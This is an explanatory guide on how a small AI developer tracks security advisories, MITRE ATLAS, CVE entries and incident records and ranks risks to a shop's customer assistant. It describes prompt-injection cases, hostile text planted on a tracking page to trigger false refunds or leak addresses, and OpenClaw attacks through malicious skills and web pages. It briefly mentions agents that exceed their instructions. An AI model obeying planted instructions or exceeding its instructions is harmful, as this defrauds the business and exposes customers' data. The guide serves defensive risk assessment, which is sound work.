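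NIST is developing more detailed requirements, but more slowly. Its Special Publication 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls, such as restricting access or keeping logs. Federal agencies must apply it, and many companies choose to. For its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, NIST is selecting and adapting controls for five situations: using a generative assistant, using a predictive model, running one agent, running several agents, and developing AI. NIST (2025) argued that linking the controls to its existing guidance on building models would help developers by letting them extend practices they already had.

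NIST published a concept paper for comment in August 2025. In January, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline for predictive AI and asked for comments by 13 February. In early December 2026 that outline was still the newest draft on the project's page, and the only later news there was the change of name in October. The shop could use the outline for its fraud model, but it would itself have to adapt the general catalogue for the assistant, which is at much greater risk from prompt injection.

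The six agencies moved faster on agents. NSA (2026) announced the joint guidance on 30 April, a day before CISA's e-mail. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as a 30-page document and the first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agentic AI from the Five Eyes, the five countries' intelligence alliance. It is meant for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026).

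According to NCSC-NZ's summary, the guidance covers threats to agents, weaknesses inside them and risks from their own behaviour, including those that come from components and connections to other systems. It covers more than attacks because an agent can do damage without an attacker. The US incident practices of October 2026 go further beyond attacks and deal chiefly with agents that exceed their instructions while a developer is training or testing them. The shop's provider should read the May guidance before adding the refund tool.

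### How late the advice on prompt injection came

Prompt injection is a good test of how quickly the agencies act, because the main dates are public. The term comes from a blog post that the programmer Simon Willison published on 12 September 2022.

The NCSC gave its warning on 30 August 2023, 352 days later. David C (2023), the agency's technical director for platforms research, told organisations to treat LLMs like a product in beta testing, which they might not let make transactions on a customer's behalf. A companion post from the NCSC defined the attack and listed its possible effects. The NCSC had already written about ChatGPT, including whether it would help criminals produce malicious software, so it may have mentioned injection in passing before the August warning.

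Full guidance came on 8 December 2025 in David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which argued that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely and should limit what it can achieve. The post covers awareness, design, making attacks harder, and monitoring, in sections that David C aligned with the ETSI specification.

| Event | Date | Days since the term appeared |
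|---|---|---|
| Willison's post | 12 September 2022 | 0 |
| NCSC warning | 30 August 2023 | 352 |
| Detailed NCSC guidance | 8 December 2025 | 1,183 |

Between the last two dates, the NCSC mentioned prompt injection in its 2023 guidelines, and the UK government cited the indirect form in its 2025 code. But developers waited three years and three months for the agency's detailed advice on this attack.

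How much the wait mattered depends on what the developer was building. A shop that followed the August 2023 warning would not have let its assistant handle refunds, and it didn't need the later post to make that decision. The 352 days before the warning were the most dangerous, because a team that relied on the NCSC might not have known there was a problem. The 27 months between the warning and the later post hurt companies that had decided to connect an LLM to powerful tools anyway and needed to know how to do it with less risk.

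This is one case, and probably a slow one, because prompt injection was a new type of weakness and few companies were building on LLMs in September 2022. The advice on agents took about five months, if measured from OWASP's list. Even a report on a meeting can take that long. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026 and announced the results on 2 November in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). A developer could reasonably expect to wait months for guidance on a new kind of attack and years for formal controls. Alerts about faults in particular products come much sooner because there is less to work out.

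### How far to rely on the agencies

Security agencies have information that companies don't. The NSA says adversaries are already using and testing tools against AI systems, and it can use intelligence to see which ones. Victims may also tell an agency about an attack they would never announce publicly. If the NSA and its partners give a threat unusual prominence, they may have a reason they cannot publish.

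Secrecy also makes the advice harder to assess. Agencies may describe a threat without saying how often they have seen it, who was targeted, or how well it worked, so a developer can't easily tell a common attack from a theoretical one. Some secrecy is necessary. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that DualChem's developers withheld its data so that models couldn't learn the test in advance. But a developer who sees only the scores can't check whether the questions resemble its own use.

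One advantage of following agencies is that they don't sell security products. David C advises readers to beware of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection, and a company that sells such products has little reason to give that advice. But the agencies serve their governments. CAISI's tasks include opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and securing US dominance of international standards. Most of the recent assessments of named models on its public list concern Chinese ones. The findings may be sound, but the lack of a similar report on an American model isn't evidence that the model is safer.

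Staff changes are another weakness. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported in July that the centre's head had resigned after three months, leaving the director of NIST temporarily in charge. In October, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the departure of Lindsey Cerkovnik, who had helped oversee the tracking of software flaws. An executive order in June had given CISA and other agencies new work, including a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software vulnerabilities, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (ANSI, 2026).

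This makes it unwise to depend on one country's agencies, because budgets and priorities can change after an election and an excellent feed may slow down without any announcement. It doesn't prove that the agencies' work has got worse, and both CISA and CAISSI put their names to new guidance in October.

### A routine for a small company

Suppose the firm behind the shop's assistant has twenty employees and no security department. It could divide the reading like this.

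| Feed | Reader | How often | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's advisories by e-mail, and the home country's alerts (IPA's in Japan) | Engineer on duty | Every working day | Faults in products that the system uses |
| NCSC, ASD's ACSC and Japan AI Safety Institute publications | Lead engineer | Weekly | New guidance, and changes to old guidance |
| IPA's AI security digest | Lead engineer | Each issue | Attacks on similar systems |
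| NIST's cybersecurity bulletins, ETSI's news | Whoever handles contracts and audits | Monthly | New versions, drafts and deadlines for comments |
| CAISSI and the UK's AI Security Institute | Whoever chooses the model | Monthly, and before changing models | Results for models in use or under consideration |

The reading load is manageable, as IPA's August digest averages slightly less than a page a day. Every reader needs a deputy to cover holidays, because attacks continue while people are away.

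The feeds mix urgent and less urgent messages. CISA sent the guidance on agents to the same mailing list as its security advisories, so an engineer looking for faults to repair that morning might have deleted it as irrelevant. Teams can prevent this by having the engineer on duty handle any message that names a product and a fix, and sending anything else about AI to the lead engineer.

The firm should keep one log for everything, which can be a spreadsheet. For each document, the log should record the title, version and publication date, the date somebody read it, the part of the system it concerns, the decision, the reason for it, and the name of the person who made it. An entry for the guidance on agents might record that the lead engineer read it on 7 May, that the assistant could not yet issue refunds, and that the team must reread the guidance before anyone adds the refund tool.

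Entries that lead to no action are worth keeping, because a report that was irrelevant in June may matter if the assistant gains a new tool in October. The log should list documents by title rather than by agency, or the guidance on agents could appear six times. The firm should also save a copy of each document, since agencies rename projects, move pages and revise texts.

With both dates in the log, the firm can measure its own delay. If the NCSC takes a year to warn about an attack and the warning then sits unread for three months, those three months are the only part the firm controls, and it can easily shorten them. Once a quarter, somebody should also look for feeds that have stopped posting and check the agency's website to find out why. The agency may have had nothing to report, or it may have started publishing under another name.

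## Following attack catalogues, vulnerability databases, incident records and research

Agencies can take months to describe a new kind of attack, so developers also need sources closer to the people who discover attacks. The Japanese government has published two lists of such sources. In the 2025 appendix to the business guidelines, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications names five: conferences and journals, developers' communities, open-source projects (whose code anyone can read and reuse), the media, and JVN iPedia, IPA's database of software flaws. In December 2025, the ministry's expert group, the AI Security Subcommittee, listed ten and noted what each is good for.

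Developers should use both lists, because the subcommittee's has no database of software flaws and the ministry's has no catalogue of attacks on AI or record of incidents. The ministry also gives arXiv as an example of a journal, which could lead readers to trust arXiv too much. The subcommittee correctly describes it as an archive where researchers post papers, often before other experts have reviewed them.

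The subcommittee has little to say about the weaknesses of its sources, so the table adds them.

| Source | Which list | Good for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Both | The earliest news of new methods | Often no outside expert has checked the paper |
| Security conferences, such as Black Hat and USENIX Security | Both | Practical attacks on real products | Organisers prefer striking results, and talks come months after the work |
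| JVN iPedia | Ministry | Flaws in named products, in Japanese | It covers software faults far better than the behaviour of models |
| MITRE ATLAS | Subcommittee | Names for attacks, with countermeasures | Readers may take an entry as a sign that the attack is common |
| AI Incident Database | Subcommittee | Harm that has already happened | It depends on what people notice and report |
| AI Security Portal, run by KDDI Research | Subcommittee | An organised overview of research and foreign guidelines, in Japanese | Its editors need time to read and sort new work |
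| White papers from agencies and research institutes | Subcommittee | A connected account of scattered findings | They come late |
| Product information from security and AI companies | Subcommittee | Defences that a company can buy or switch on | The seller profits from alarm |
| News sites and technical blogs | Both | Quick notice of an event | Headlines leave out versions and conditions |
| Social media | Both | The fastest warnings, sometimes from the discoverer | Numbers spread without the method behind them |
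| GitHub and other open-source projects | Both | Working defences, and discussion of faults | Anyone can publish there, including attackers |

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government, keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS began in October 2020 as a joint project with Microsoft and others, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general.

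ATLAS has four main kinds of entry. A tactic is an attacker's intermediate goal, such as stealing passwords. A technique is a method of achieving that goal, and some techniques divide into sub-techniques. A mitigation makes a technique harder to use or limits the damage. A case study traces one attack or demonstration through the techniques it involved. CyberDefenders counts 16 tactics in the May 2026 release, 14 of which come from ATT&CK. The other two are specific to AI: gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for example by practising on a copy.

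Suppose an engineer at the shop's provider wants to look up the attack in which the stranger plants instructions on the courier's tracking page. ATLAS lists it as indirect prompt injection, under the tactic "execution", because the stranger gets the system to carry out instructions. The mitigations MITRE pairs with it include restricting which tools an agent can call when it is handling untrusted material. ATLAS is more convenient for seeing how an attack unfolds and what might stop it, but NIST's classification is better for settling definitions. NIST (2026) released a new draft of that classification, focused on agents, on 9 November.

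MITRE began grading techniques by strength of evidence in autumn 2025. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a "feasible" technique has worked in research, and a "demonstrated" one has worked in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system. A "realized" technique is one that an attacker has used in a real incident. Readers can now filter the catalogue by grade (Cunningham and Dotter, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, 2026).

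The grades are the most useful part of ATLAS for a small team, but they are easy to misread. Each reflects the strongest evidence from anywhere, so one successful attack is enough for "realized", however many others failed. A technique may also stay at "demonstrated" because victims never reported the attacks. The grade is therefore a poor guide to how common an attack is, and the team has to check separately whether its own system is exposed.

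### How fast the catalogue is growing

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0.0, autumn 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| 5.1.0, November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| 2026.05, May 2026 | 16 | 101 | About 69 | 35 | 57 |

The first row comes from MITRE's updates page, and the second from MITRE's changelog as quoted in Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. For May 2026, CyberDefenders gives the numbers of techniques and case studies, and the training company EC-Council gives the number of mitigations. A copy of MITRE's data file at AICSR has the same 16 tactics and 101 techniques.

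The number of techniques in the catalogue increased by 53% and the number of case studies by 73% between autumn 2025 and May 2026. Attacks may not have increased nearly as much, because a catalogue also grows when more people write entries for it, especially in the areas they work on. Cunningham and Dotter attribute more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques to a project with sixteen companies, five of them banks. MITRE also worked with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, on the additions of autumn 2025, nearly all of which concerned agents.

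In 2026 MITRE moved to monthly releases, numbered by year and month. A new release may contain little new content. In the file for release 2026.07, MITRE (2026) still gave 27 May as the date of the last modification, either because the matrix had not changed or because nobody had updated the date. Comparing the entries themselves is safer, and a program can do this easily because MITRE publishes the whole catalogue as one file, according to its notes at Ecosyste.ms. The lead engineer then has to read only the differences each month.

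The names of catalogue entries also change. In autumn 2025 MITRE renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation", so a company's log should record each entry's name, ID number and catalogue release.

ATT&CK, MITRE's general catalogue, is also starting to cover AI. Version 20, released on 13 October 2026, adds AI-focused techniques to the part on company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026) lists prompt injection and data theft through AI agents among them. The additions should help companies whose security staff have never used ATLAS, though the same attack may now have a different number in each catalogue.

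### The report on OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that can act across a user's computer and online accounts without constant supervision. People connect it to messaging services such as WhatsApp and Slack, and extend it with add-ons called skills. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation* (MITRE, 2026) analyses four cases dated between 25 January and 3 February 2026. MITRE published it on 9 February, six days after the last case, as its first "rapid response" report. By comparison, the NCSC took almost a year to issue its first warning about prompt injection.

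One researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, where an outsider could obtain passwords and keys for connected services. Others showed that a harmful skill in the public registry could take over a user's computer, and they raised its download count to more than 4,000 within an hour to make it look trustworthy. A researcher also found a flaw that could let an attacker take control of the computer with a malicious link. The security company HiddenLayer showed that text on a web page could give an outsider lasting control of an agent.

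MITRE matched these cases to ATLAS techniques and suggested mitigations, such as requiring human approval and limiting the agent's permissions. For three of the techniques, it wrote only "Still Under Investigation". Such gaps are reasonable in a report produced so quickly, but a team that reads a rapid report in the week it comes out should go back to it later.

Some of MITRE's conclusions go further than its evidence. It reports seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but the accompanying table includes several that it had added in autumn 2025, such as poisoning an agent's memory and changing its configuration. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) announced the report as a guide to what attackers are likely to do. But the report's four cases all came from researchers, who choose what to investigate partly because it is new or impressive,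 so the cases can show what is possible but are weak evidence of what criminals will do most often.

Other publishers' accounts of ATLAS case studies are less reliable than MITRE's. Adversa AI's *OpenClaw attacks* (2026) calls the four demonstrations "four confirmed attack cases". CyberDefenders describes ATLAS case studies in general as real attacks, although its first example is an exercise in which Microsoft staff attacked a Microsoft model. A developer who finds an alarming ATLAS case on a vendor's website should read MITRE's version before acting on it.

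Criminals did attack OpenClaw users through malicious skills. The security company Conscia reports 341 of them in the registry, about 12% of the total, and most installed software that steals data from Mac computers. This evidence came from scans of the registry, not from MITRE's four cases.

OpenClaw's own community has since used the catalogue to draft a *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, which covers the agent, its messaging connections and the skill registry. The draft is public and open to corrections, so developers could start there to see how ATLAS applies to a whole product.

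### Vulnerability databases

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a system for giving each publicly known software flaw its own number. Someone who finds a flaw usually reports it to the product's maker. That company, or another organisation with authority to assign numbers, reserves one and later publishes an entry with a description, the affected versions and links to further information. Other databases then build on the entry. JVN iPedia, for example, adds a description in Japanese and a severity score.

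A catalogue of exploited flaws is much shorter than a general vulnerability database. The best known is CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence shows that attackers have used it, and users can take a clear step to address it, such as installing an update. An engineer with forty flaws to fix should normally begin with any that appear in the catalogue. A flaw's absence is less informative, since attackers may be using it unnoticed.

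The malicious link in MITRE's report provides an example of a CVE entry for an AI product.

| Item | CVE-2026-25253 |
|---|---|
| Product | OpenClaw |
| Affected versions | 2026.1.28 and earlier |
| What the attacker must reach | A user who opens a malicious link |
| What the victim may lose | Control of the computer that runs the agent |
| Severity | 8.8 out of 10 |
| Evidence of use | A working demonstration |
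| Remedy | Update to version 2026.1.29 |

The security company Aviatrix reported the affected versions and the evidence of use, and Conscia provided the remedy. An engineer can check the installed version and update it if necessary within minutes. Conscia adds that the attack worked even on installations that accepted connections only from their own computer, so keeping an agent off the internet was not enough to protect it.

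The severity score describes how bad the flaw could be for a typical user. A company that doesn't use OpenClaw faces no risk from the flaw, while one that gives OpenClaw access to its payment system could lose more than a typical user would.

Of MITRE's four cases, only this one has a CVE number. The other three lack one for reasons that show the limits of the CVE system. The open control panels resulted from how people had set up the software. The harmful skill came from a third party, and removing it would not stop the next one. HiddenLayer's demonstration relied on a weakness that LLMs share, which has no version number and no single fix.

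A product can still receive a CVE number for a prompt injection if its maker can change something that blocks the attack. But the entry will describe that product and that fix, so a provider that searches for its own product's name won't find an entry about a competitor's assistant, even if the same hostile web page would mislead both. Prompt injection as a general weakness can't enter CISA's catalogue, no matter how often attackers exploit it, because it has neither a CVE number nor a complete remedy.

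Vulnerability databases still matter to AI developers because much of an AI system is ordinary software. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on AI services that their owners had left open to the internet. One target was LiteLLM, a gateway through which companies send requests to different models. The attackers collected passwords and keys and used the victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency, without needing to mislead a model.

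To use CVE entries, the shop's provider needs a list of the software in its system, including packages installed as dependencies of other packages, so that nobody has to remember whether the assistant uses LiteLLM. A program can then compare the list with new entries every day and alert the engineer on duty.

### Incident records

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm, or near harm, involving AI. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group those about the same event. The subcommittee is probably too hopeful in expecting the database to help developers learn about the latest attacks and countermeasures quickly, because most reports are news articles, which rarely explain a technical failure in enough detail for an engineer to prevent it. Many incidents also involve no attack on an AI system. They include accidents, unfair decisions, and frauds in which the AI followed the criminal's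 instructions.

The database also misses attacks that are never made public. If the shop's assistant gave one customer another's address, the case would enter the database only if somebody noticed, told a journalist or published an account, and somebody then submitted it. A dramatic failure at a famous company is much more likely to be recorded than a less noticeable leak at a small one. Entries could rise because of more attacks, more use of AI, or more interest from reporters.

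The database is better for studying consequences. Before letting the assistant issue refunds, the shop's provider could look up cases in which chatbots made costly mistakes and see who paid. Such cases would also help an engineer persuade a manager that the danger is real. MITRE runs a separate incident-sharing database for ATLAS, through which companies can report attacks on their own systems.

### Reports from AI companies

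AI companies can see attacks that outsiders can't, because they keep records of how people use their models. For example, *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (Davison, 2026) summarises a report on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

The report covers only the accounts that Anthropic caught, so it leaves out people who avoided detection, used a competitor's service or ran a downloaded model. Better detection could raise the total even if misuse fell. The report is also mainly about people using AI to attack others rather than attacks on AI systems. The shop's provider can learn something from it about how capable its attackers may be, but not much about how they would mislead its assistant.

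Companies also choose what to publish. A laboratory benefits from showing that it catches criminals, and has less reason to describe an attack that it missed for months. Security vendors have a similar bias. Microsoft sells protection against the attacks that Gund and Maniath describe, and filed their article partly under "Detection and protection success stories". Their evidence may be good, but the article is unlikely to describe Microsoft's failures. The most useful parts of such reports are the methods and warning signs, which a developer can compare with its own logs.

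### Preprints and social media

Preprints, such as those on arXiv, are usually the first detailed account of a new attack, and they often include enough information for another team to repeat the experiment. They are biased towards successful attacks, because papers about failed attempts are less likely to attract readers and many researchers would never write them. Researchers may test small or old models because these cost less to run, and the provider may have replaced the tested version by the time anyone reads the paper.

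A company with twenty employees can find most of the arXiv papers that might matter to the shop's assistant by searching weekly for a few terms, such as "prompt injection" and "agent". The engineer can read each paper's abstract and description of the tests, log the paper, and check three months later whether anyone has confirmed or contradicted its findings.

Social media is faster still, but its claims need the most checking. In March 2026 the security company Tech Jack Solutions (2026) passed on a Reddit post about a scan that had found some 18,000 OpenClaw installations open to the internet. MITRE's researcher had found hundreds in January. The number may have grown, the two searches may have counted different things, or one count may be wrong. Tech Jack Solutions warned that nobody had independently verified the scan, but people can easily repeat the number without the warning. The post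 gave OpenClaw users good reason to check their own settings that day, but it was not reliable enough for estimating how many people were at risk.

### Six questions to ask of any report

The same six questions work for a preprint, a vendor's blog post or an entry in a catalogue.

The engineer should first find out who demonstrated the attack and what they gain from demonstrating it. Five articles that all trace back to one blog post count as one piece of evidence.

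The report should also name the system and version, with a date, so that developers can check the claim. A general statement such as "chatbots are vulnerable" is of little use to them. Results for a model tested without its surrounding software may differ from those for a complete product with filters and access limits.

Developers can next consider what access the attacker needs. An attack that requires the model's parameters is no immediate threat to a company that keeps them private, unless the attacker can develop it on a similar public model. An attack that requires only publishing a web page could threaten any assistant that reads web pages.

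The engineer should then look for how many times the attack was tried and how often it worked. If it succeeded in 45 of 50 independent trials, the true rate is probably between 79% and 96%. If it failed in all 50, the true rate could still be nearly 6%. The reported rate also depends on whether the paper counts attempts or tasks. An attack that succeeds in 10% of attempts will succeed in about 65% of tasks if the attacker has ten independent attempts at each, so two papers could report 10% and 65% for the same attack.

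It also matters whether anyone else has repeated the result. A fix from the product's maker is good evidence that the flaw was real, but the same result from a second team on another model is better evidence of a general weakness.

Finally, the engineer should ask whether criminals have used the attack, because criminal use strengthens the case for acting quickly. If there is no sign of it, the attack may be impractical or just new.

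Here are the answers for two of the OpenClaw cases.

| Question | The malicious link (CVE-2026-25253) | HiddenLayer's web page |
|---|---|---|
| Who shows it? | A security researcher | A company that sells AI security |
| On which system and version? | OpenClaw 2026.1.28 and earlier | OpenClaw; MITRE gives no version |
| With what access? | A user who opens the link | A page that the agent reads |
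| How often did it work? | MITRE gives no rate | MITRE gives no rate |
| Has anyone repeated it? | OpenClaw's developers issued a fix | MITRE mentions no repetition |
| Have criminals used it? | Aviatrix lists only a demonstration | MITRE describes only a demonstration |

The evidence for the malicious link is better, but the shop's provider doesn't use OpenClaw and can log the attack as irrelevant. HiddenLayer's result is less certain but more relevant to the provider, because the shop's assistant also reads web pages written by strangers. The engineer should check HiddenLayer's original account for the missing version and success rate, and ask the testers to test how the assistant handles a hostile page.

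## Deciding which reported attacks matter to a system

A credible report may still be irrelevant to the shop, as the malicious OpenClaw link was. The provider's team has to identify which parts of its system the attack could affect, check whether an attacker could get the necessary access, and estimate how likely and how harmful the attack would be. The team then chooses to fix the weakness, limit the damage, watch for developments or accept the risk, and records who is responsible and when to review the decision.

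### Matching the attack to the system

The team should extend its software list to cover every part of the system, including the model and its version, the tools, the document stores, the interfaces, and the outside pages the assistant reads. For each part, the team should note who can change it or send text through it. In the consultation on Japan's technical guideline, Fujitsu suggested adding examples of what companies should protect, such as system prompts, model parameters and computing capacity. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications did not change the text, because what needs protecting depends on a system's purpose and the terms on which a company provides it. Each company therefore has to write its own list, and can start from the threat model it made in the planning stage.

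A team can dismiss some reports immediately. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) gives the example of an organisation with no database management system, which therefore faces no risk from SQL injection, an attack on database queries. For a flaw in a software package, comparing product names is usually enough. For an attack on a model, the team has to compare what the attack relies on, such as the web page in HiddenLayer's demonstration, with how its own system works. If nobody knows whether a supplier uses an affected product, the team should keep the report open until the supplier answers.

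The team can then ask who could reach the relevant part. The courier's staff write most of the tracking page, but if it also displays notes from senders, anyone who posts a parcel can add text for the assistant to read. The ministry's final guideline gives two imaginary chatbots as examples. One answers employees' questions from company documents, so the likely attackers are people inside the organisation. The other is open to the public and fetches information from the internet, so its attackers include anyone who can publish a web page. A report about hostile web pages would be urgent for the second chatbot and probably irrelevant to the first.

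### Estimating likelihood and harm

The AI Security Subcommittee named the size of a threat's impact and its likelihood as two factors for deciding which threats to deal with. It cited NIST's definition of risk, which combines them. The ministry kept both factors in the final guideline, which it published on 27 March 2026 according to its *Results of the public comment solicitation* (2026).

PwC Consulting told the ministry that providers can judge an attack's impact fairly easily from the money at stake and the number of users affected, but need help estimating its likelihood. In response, the ministry added two factors to consider: whether the system has outside connections, and what kind of people use it. Both factors make an attack on the shop's assistant more likely, because it opens outside pages and anyone can chat with it.

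In NIST's method, the team first estimates how likely somebody is to start the attack within a set period, such as the next year. It then estimates how likely the attack is to cause harm once started, and combines the two estimates into an overall likelihood. The first estimate depends on what attackers want, what they can do and whom they target. If somebody is almost certain to try, it makes more sense to estimate how often attempts will happen.

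NIST accepts estimates in words, in numbers or on a scale. Words such as "high" are quick to assign, but two experts may mean different things by them, so the team should write down the reason for each rating. A firm of twenty people could use words for most reports and calculate numbers only when a decision involves a lot of money. If an update takes ten minutes and is unlikely to break anything, the engineer should install it rather than spend an hour estimating the risk.

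### Choosing a response

A fix removes the weakness, for example by updating a package or taking away a tool. Prompt injection has no complete fix, so developers usually limit what a successful attack can do, for instance by capping refund amounts.

Watching a reported attack makes sense when the danger is still small but could grow. The team must decide in advance what would change that decision, such as evidence of criminal use or a suspicious pattern in the logs. Accepting a risk means someone with authority has decided to bear the loss, usually because preventing it would cost more. If customers would suffer most of the harm, an engineer should not make that decision alone.

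Here are two invented entries in the provider's log. The second assumes that the provider uses LiteLLM, the gateway that attackers found open to the internet at other companies.

| | Hostile text on a web page | Attack on an exposed LiteLLM gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the system | Tool that opens the tracking page | Gateway to the model |
| Access needed | Ability to add text to the page | A gateway open to the internet |
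| Likelihood | High, because senders can add notes | Low, because only internal computers can connect |
| Harm | False refunds, leaked addresses | Stolen keys, large computing bills |
| Decision | Limit: cap refunds, require approval | Watch: check weekly that the gateway is still closed |
| Owner | Lead engineer, by name | Engineer in charge of servers, by name |
| Decided | 7 December 2026 | 7 December 2026 |
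| Review | 8 March 2027, or before any new tool | 7 June 2027, or after any network change |

### A worked example

Suppose the shop has given its assistant the refund tool and wants to compare indirect prompt injection with extraction of its fraud model. The expected yearly loss from each attack is the number of attempts per year times the share that succeed times the loss per success. The figures below are invented.

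| | Indirect prompt injection | Model extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 200 | 1 |
| Share that succeed | 2% | 10% |
| Loss per success | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $20,000 | $5,000 |

A successful extraction costs ten times as much as a successful injection, but the shop should expect to lose four times as much to injection as to extraction over the year. A control that costs $6,000 a year and halves the success rate of injections would save $10,000 a year, so it is worth buying. This assumes a 2% success rate without the control, which only pays for itself if that rate is above 1.2%.

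Now suppose researchers publish a new variant that succeeds 20% of the time. The expected loss from injection rises to $200,000 without any change at the shop. If the same control worked equally well against the new variant, which the provider would have to test, it would save $100,000 and leave an expected loss of $100,000. Limiting the damage may be more effective. A cap on refunds that reduced the loss per success to $500 would bring the expected loss back to $20,000 even at the higher success rate, and it would work however the attacker worded the text.

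### What the sums hide

The $20,000 is less precise than it looks because the team had to guess all three inputs. Logs include only the attempts that somebody recognised, and a success rate from a test may not hold for real attackers. If the number of attempts and the success rate could each be up to four times higher or lower than the guess, the expected loss is between $1,250 and $320,000. NIST recommends showing uncertainty, for instance by giving a range. A range this wide can still help, because the team doesn't need a better estimate if a control is worth buying even at the bottom of the range.

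An average can also hide a rare, very large loss. If 99 out of 100 successful injections cost $1,000 each and the other costs $401,000, the average is still $5,000. With four successes a year, the shop would lose $4,000 in most years and might conclude that it had been too pessimistic, but it would have about an 18% chance of at least one $401,000 loss within five years. A small company might not survive that, so the team should consider the worst plausible case separately.

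NIST warns that the worst case for a single event may understate the total loss if the event recurs. Successful injections may well come in clusters, because an attacker who finds text that works will probably reuse it before anyone notices.

The shop's figures also leave out harm to other people unless somebody adds it. If the assistant reveals a customer's address to a violent former partner, the customer could suffer terrible harm even if the shop loses little money. NIST includes harm to individuals and other organisations in its definition of impact, and it allows a company to assess different kinds of harm separately instead of combining them into one number. The provider should record harm to customers on its own line, so that a low dollar figure can't cancel it out.

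Finally, an attacker who meets a defence may wait, change methods or choose another target, which NIST calls "threat shifting". The $10,000 saving depends on attackers giving up when they are blocked on the tracking page, but some may try the chat window instead.

### When to review a decision

The subcommittee recommends reviewing defences on a continuing basis, and names a change to the base model and new training of the LLM as occasions to do so. Frequent reviews may sometimes be desirable, but they cost money, so it advises companies to decide how often to review based on what the system is for. The ministry kept this advice in the final guideline.

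Replacing the base model or training it further can change how often an attack succeeds. A new base model may resist last year's injections but be vulnerable to others, and further training can weaken a model's earlier training to refuse instructions. A provider that rents its model may not notice when the model changes, so it should ask the supplier to announce new versions in advance.

The shop needs reviews on more than these two occasions, because both concern only the model. A new tool increases the harm that a successful attack can do, and a new data source gives more people a way to reach the assistant. Either should trigger a review before it goes live. A serious alert should too, especially if it reports criminal use of an attack the team had decided to watch or accept.

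Because the log records which part of the system each attack concerns, the team only has to reread the entries affected by a change. If it added the refund tool, it would review the entries on prompt injection but not the one on extraction of the fraud model. Each decision also needs an expiry date in case nothing triggers a review, since NIST describes the validity of any risk assessment as "bounded in time". A small firm might choose three months for risks involving payments or personal data, and six for the rest.

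### How soon attackers gain new abilities

A team may accept a risk because few people have the skill to carry out the attack. That can change quickly, as AI models increasingly provide the skill. Developers of closed models, which people can use only through a company's interface, can monitor customers and ban criminals. Developers don't have that control over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

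Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the gap between open-weight and closed models in October 2026. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3's score as 160, which falls between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models in October scored 171.

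If the gap stays the same, an attack that only the best closed models could carry out in October 2026 will be possible with a downloaded model by April or May 2027. A provider that accepted a risk because the attack was too difficult should review that risk well before then.

Other estimates suggest leaving a margin. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. For general ability, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found a shorter average gap, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found one shorter still.

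| Estimate | Date | Ability measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days for the best open-weight model |

The two cybersecurity estimates don't prove that the gap widened between July and October. AISI compared release dates, whereas Mantell and Stewart counted back from October, and they used different tests. In a December update, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI found that the gap was roughly unchanged, although open-weight models had become more capable.

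Epoch AI's estimate is a poor guide to attacks on the assistant's model. Epoch AI assembled a cybersecurity index to assess an earlier Anthropic model from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measured how well AI could build attacks on software flaws. Planting text on a tracking page doesn't require that skill, so the shop can't assume it has six months before new injections arrive. The estimate is more relevant to attacks on the packages and servers around the model.

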